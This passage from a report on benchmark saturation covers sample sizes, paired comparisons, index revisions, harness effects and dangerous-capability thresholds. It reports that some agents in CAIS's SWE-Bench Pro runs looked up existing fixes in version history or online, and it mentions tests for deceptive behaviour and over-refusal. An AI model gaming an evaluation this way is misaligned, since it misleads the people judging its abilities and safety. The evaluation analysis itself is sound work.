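items = 2.80² × (0.96 × 0.04 + 0.94 × 0.06)/0.02² ≈ 1,860

The table compares ways to reduce that number. The paired rows are based on Wang's rule and the assumption that a quarter of the paired variance is data noise, a share at the upper end of what Wang's HumanEval results imply.

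| Method | Items needed | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one try per item | 1,860 | 1,860 |
| Unpaired, four tries per item | 1,340 | 5,350 |
| Paired, one try per item | 930 | 930 |
| Paired, four tries per item | 410 | 1,630 |
| Harder items, unpaired, one try | 340 | 340 |
| Harder items, paired, one try | 170 | 170 |

Pairing should come first because it requires no new data if the item-level results exist. After that, adding a new item always helps more than repeating an existing one, because it reduces both data noise and prediction noise. Repeats make sense when items are expensive to write, as in research mathematics. Under these assumptions, though, no number of repeats would be enough on a test with fewer than about 230 items.

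Harder items help most in separating the models. A model that scores 96% has 1.53 times the odds of success of one that scores 94%. If that odds ratio holds on items that the two models solve about half the time, the gap between their scores grows from 2 to 10.6 percentage points. It may not hold, because harder tasks can require different skills.

A single run of a very small test can't show a 2-point gap. The corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, including the public ones, so each problem is worth 2.3 points.

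Removing easy items can widen the gap between two models' scores, but unlike adding hard items, it provides no new evidence about which model is stronger. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics problems. For its index, Artificial Analysis counts only 40, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. Suppose two models solve all 30 and score 93% and 90% on the full set. On the remaining 40 problems they score 87.8% and 82.5%, so the gap grows from 3 points to 5.3. Their results still differ on the same problems, so a paired test gives the same result. Removing the easy problems gives CritPt more influence on the index, because it stretches such gaps by a factor of 70/40. Failing one of those 30 problems also no longer lowers a new model's score.

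### Archiving an old test

Vals AI archived GPQA Diamond because scores had saturated. It keeps the old results online but no longer tests new models on it. Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its index in September 2026 but still runs it on new releases.

The second policy preserves more information. If each score on Vals AI's list came from a single run, Wang's rule could separate the top model from 121 others, but not from the 16 directly below it. The benchmark also still separates small models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.4 Nano score 50.8%, 63.4% and 77.5%, and consecutive scores differ by more than three standard errors. Someone choosing a cheap model today would benefit from seeing the newest ones on the same list.

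### Replacing parts of an index

An index can drop a saturated test without starting over, but its scores change meaning each time. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which revised three benchmarks, removed three, and added two: FrontierCode 2.0 for programming and Terminal-Bench-Science for scientific research tasks. Unchanged tests make up only 35% of the new index's weight.

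The ranking changed immediately. Pearl (2026) reports in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had entered the old index in fourth place a week earlier. In version 5 it scored 46 points, behind at least six other models. Artificial Analysis already counted Kimi as the best open-weight model, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall widened from 3 points to 12.

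The models hadn't changed between the two versions, so the change in the gap came from the index. The old tests may have been too easy to show a real difference, or the new ones may require skills that Kimi lacks. Kimi ranked first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which kept its 10% weight, so the drop must come from other parts of the index. Publishing the gap separately for the old, revised and new tests would show which parts produced it.

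Version 5 still doesn't clearly separate first place from second. Claude Opus 5.5 has 58 points, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. The standard error of an index gap follows from the weights *w* and the standard errors of the gaps on the individual tests:

SE(index gap) = √(sum of *w*² × SE(gap on each test)²)

If scores are near 50% and the noise divides as in the cost table, this gives about 1.1 points, excluding one component that uses head-to-head ratings. A gap must then exceed at least 2.1 points to be significant. Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 15% of the weight but only 70 tasks, contributes the most noise.

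Replacement benchmarks can soon need replacing themselves. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted new versions of two agent benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench, which it said would "better separate frontier models." It replaced both in September. Every test in the January version of its index had been changed or removed by version 5. Artificial Analysis had held back updates earlier in the year to keep the index stable during major model launches, but then decided that models were improving too fast to wait. It now publishes a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one continuous scale.

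Repairs can be just as short-lived. In September, Artificial Analysis corrected 16 answer keys in AA-LCR, its 100-question test of reasoning over long documents. In October, it removed the test from the index. The corrections made the scores more accurate, but 100 questions were still too few to separate close models. When models score between 80% and 90%, a paired comparison on 100 questions needs a gap of at least 6 to 8 points to be statistically significant. Maintainers can calculate this minimum gap before they start a repair.

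### Switching to a harder successor

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs a public dashboard of AI capabilities. As models approached the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified, CAIS replaced it on the dashboard with SWE-Bench Pro, which covers four programming languages instead of one. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the change as a way to get a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

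The harder tasks allowed larger differences between models' scores, but the choice of harness could still reverse the ranking. CAIS tested all models in the same simple harness, Terminus-2, and compared some of the results with the developers' own.

| SWE-Bench Pro score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS, in Terminus-2 | 50.5% | 56.7% | Claude, by 6.2 points |
| Reported by the developers | 57.7% | 53.4% | GPT, by 4.3 points |

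CAIS also found that agents could look up the answers. Some searched the project's version history for the existing fix, and others tried to get it from the internet. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub. It warned that the official copies of the benchmark might still have the problem, so scores from different copies may not be comparable.

The replacement may also have been more faulty than the original, since OpenAI's audits found a larger share of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. Anyone planning a switch can reduce this risk by auditing a random sample of the replacement's tasks and running both benchmarks on the same models for a while.

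OpenAI asked for new benchmarks that experienced software developers build specifically for testing models. FrontierCode 2.0 comes close to this. Cognition, an AI company, built it with open-source maintainers, and it grades whether a code change is good enough to merge. An attempt scores zero if a scanner detects that the agent looked up the solution. These choices address known faults in older coding benchmarks, but an AI judge does part of the grading, and its judgments need to be checked separately.

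### Keeping an old test as a check on reliability

Models that are good at hard problems can still make mistakes on easy ones. Vendrow and colleagues argue that the usual practice of retiring a benchmark once models score 90% to 95% removes the incentive to fix the remaining errors. They propose measuring a model's "reliability frontier," the hardest kind of task it consistently performs without error.

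A reliability check requires correct answer keys and a search for patterns in the errors. For example, Vendrow and colleagues found several models that, when asked which of two events came second, named the first more than 85% of the time. If such questions were rare, a model could fail this way and still average 98%.

The number of questions limits how much reliability a perfect score can show. By the 3/*m* rule used for audits, a perfect score on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions means, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1.1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 questions answered without error.

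Old tests can also catch regressions, where a new model does worse than its predecessor. OpenAI says in its 2026 system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a report on the model's tests and risks, that it uses a set of earlier tests for deceptive behavior mainly for this purpose. If all recent models score 99% on a test, it can't show which is best, but a new model scoring 90% would be an obvious warning.

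### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers also test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Such a test has to show whether a model is below a threshold at which the developer would add safeguards or withhold the model, but it doesn't have to separate models from one another.

Let *t* be the score that a model exactly at the threshold would get. The test can rule out a dangerous level of ability only if

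score + 1.645 × SE < *t*

Suppose the test has 100 items and *t* is 80%.

| Model's score | Upper 95% limit | Can the test rule out that the model has reached the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | Yes |
| 75% | 82% | No |
| 97% | close to 100% | No |
| 99% | close to 100% | No |

The test can't separate the last two models, but that doesn't matter here because neither can be treated as safe on this evidence. By Lord's reasoning about test design, the most useful items are those that a model at the threshold would solve about half the time.

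A model can score at the ceiling without being dangerous, for example if the items cover only textbook knowledge but causing harm would also require laboratory skills. In that case *t* is effectively above 100%, and no score on the test can show whether the model has reached the threshold. The developer then has to use a more realistic test or treat the model as if it had passed the threshold.

Developers have done the latter. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave meaningful help with such weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a system card from the same year, reported no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI treated it as "High" capability anyway. By 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* rated all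 three GPT-5.6 models High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. OpenAI now needs tests that show whether these models fall short of the next level, Critical, rather than of High.

### Errors that make a model look safe

Faulty items can hide a danger in a test of dangerous capabilities, whereas in an ordinary benchmark they mostly shrink the gaps between models. Suppose every model fails 30 of the 100 items because those items are defective. A model that solves 95% of the sound items then scores 66.5%, with an upper limit of 74%. Both figures are below the 80% threshold, so the model would be wrongly cleared. The error would be smaller if the threshold came from experts who had taken the same faulty test. OpenAI gives this kind of risk as a reason for its coding audits, since flawed tests can misrepresent the evidence that a model is safe.

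A weak harness has the same effect. GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% in Terminus-2 and 50.7% in OpenAI's own Codex. Testing all models in one harness, as CAIS does, is reasonable for comparing them, but a safety test should use the setup in which each model performs best, because someone trying to cause harm can choose the setup too.

Readers can't judge this unless the developer describes the setup. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a published reporting standard and found that examples of test material and detailed lists of test conditions were among the weakest parts of all the reports.

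### What replaces a saturated safety test

When automated tests stop being informative, developers can turn to studies with people. In Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4, trials measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, and experts also tried to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the highly specialized expertise needed to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examines the public evidence for that conclusion and notes the dependence on human-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test it could identify for this threshold, a task in designing RNA sequences, dates from May 2026.

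Studies with people are closer to the real risk, but they are usually small. Suppose 20 people attempt a task with a model's help and 20 without it, and half of each group succeeds. The standard error of the difference is 15.8 points, so the upper 95% limit on the benefit from the model is 26 points even though the groups did equally well. If both groups again succeeded at the same rate, a developer who would worry about a 10-point benefit would need about 135 people in each group to bring that limit down to 10 points.

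Another response is to rely less on any single cutoff. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 to put less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. One saturated test then matters less, but outsiders may find it harder to check how the developer reached its conclusion.

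Tests of a model's safeguards need different treatment because a high score is the goal. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent card calls its standard test for refusing forbidden requests "relatively saturated" and says it no longer gives a useful signal of small changes in safety. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* also marks a 450-prompt test as saturated. That test checks whether models refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous. A model that handled all 450 prompts correctly could still have an error rate of up to 0.67%, or 6,700 mistakes in a million similar requests. To detect rarer failures, a developer needs more prompts or harder ones.
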